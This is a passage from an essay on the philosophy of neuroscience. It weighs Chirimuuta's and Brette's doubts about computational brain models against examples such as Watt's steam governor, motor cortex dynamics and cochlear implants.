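The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that even successful models reveal computations that exist in the brain independently of the research. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) she argues that neuroscientists simplify the brain twice. In the laboratory, they keep the animal still, show it striped patches and average over many trials. Then they fit a simple model to the results. She accepts that the models are useful and that treating the brain as a computer is a productive way to simplify it. But she thinks it is a mistake to assume that a pattern partly produced by the researchers' choices is the brain's own design.

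The account of V1 neurons as edge detectors is a good example for her argument. It works well for striped patches on a screen, but in 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that neuroscientists understood only 10 to 20 percent of how V1 operates under natural conditions.

One reply is that a simplification can still reveal a fact about the thing it simplifies. A map of an underground railway distorts distances and leaves out the streets, but it shows the stations in the right order. One can test whether a model is like this by changing the conditions, since a pattern produced by laboratory conditions should disappear outside them. The mouse twin learned from natural films and then predicted responses to striped patches, so it had learned something that applied beyond the films.

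Chirimuuta could correctly answer that those mice also watched with their heads fixed. But no experiment removes every simplification, so her argument would also apply to physics and chemistry, where few people conclude that the models describe nothing real. Her argument is strongest against models that predict activity under one set of conditions and have never been tested with a perturbation.

### The steam governor

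Critics who deny that the brain processes messages step by step need another account of what it does. The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered one in 1995, based on the device James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century to keep their speed steady. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve.

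An engineer could do the same job with a device that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's governor performs none of these steps. The angle θ of its arms follows

d²θ/dt² = ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the strength of gravity and r the friction at the hinges. The engine's speed in turn depends on θ through the valve, so the two continuously affect each other.

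If the governor's arms are 30 centimetres long, they settle at an angle of 34 degrees at one turn a second and 55 degrees at 1.2 turns. When the engine suddenly speeds up from one to 1.2, the arms are still at 34 degrees for a moment. Because of this lag, van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed, and he suggested that much of cognition works like the governor. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve responds to it. Bechtel has the stronger argument by the tests that Pohl and colleagues describe, since a representation can lag behind what it represents.

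The dynamical approach has nevertheless been productive. In 2012 Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues studied motor cortex in monkeys reaching for targets. Single cells fired in complicated patterns that matched no one feature of the movement. But the cells' combined activity rotated in a similar way during different reaches, as if its starting state largely determined what came next. Researchers had missed this pattern when they asked what each cell encodes.

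Brette prefers dynamical explanations but concedes that they have a limit. A cat could, in principle, find a sound by turning its head until both ears hear it equally loudly. But real cats can direct their eyes to the source of a click that lasts a tenth of a millisecond, even though the sound ends long before they finish moving. Something in the cat must therefore still depend on where the sound came from after it has ended. Brette accepts calling this a representation, as long as neuroscientists think of it as a continuing process and not as a stored form. His remaining disagreement with the more careful defenders of coding is more about vocabulary than about brains.

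### Organisms that nobody engineered

Brette's 2026 book, *The brain, in theory*, extends the criticism to reverse engineering itself. The summary on his website lists reverse engineering with code, computation and optimisation among the engineering concepts on which mainstream brain theories rest. Engineers use knowledge to build things for a purpose, and nobody built living organisms that way. In *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, an interview presented by Middlebrooks in April 2026, Brette argued that coding, information, representation, computation and prediction are all insufficient to explain cognition.

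The heart also evolved, and Harnad cites it as an organ that scientists have successfully reverse engineered, because an artificial heart can replace it and pump blood. An evolved organ can therefore be reverse engineered. Brette's objection is a reason not to expect the neat, separate parts that an engineer would have designed, and the crab's stomach circuit, which works with many different settings, supports his view.

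The nearest equivalent in the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which replaces damaged cells of the inner ear with electrodes that stimulate the auditory nerve according to the pitch and loudness of sounds. Many deaf people can follow speech with one. The implant works at the edge of the nervous system, where engineers know what the missing cells did and where even Brette allows that describing neurons in terms of communication can be useful.
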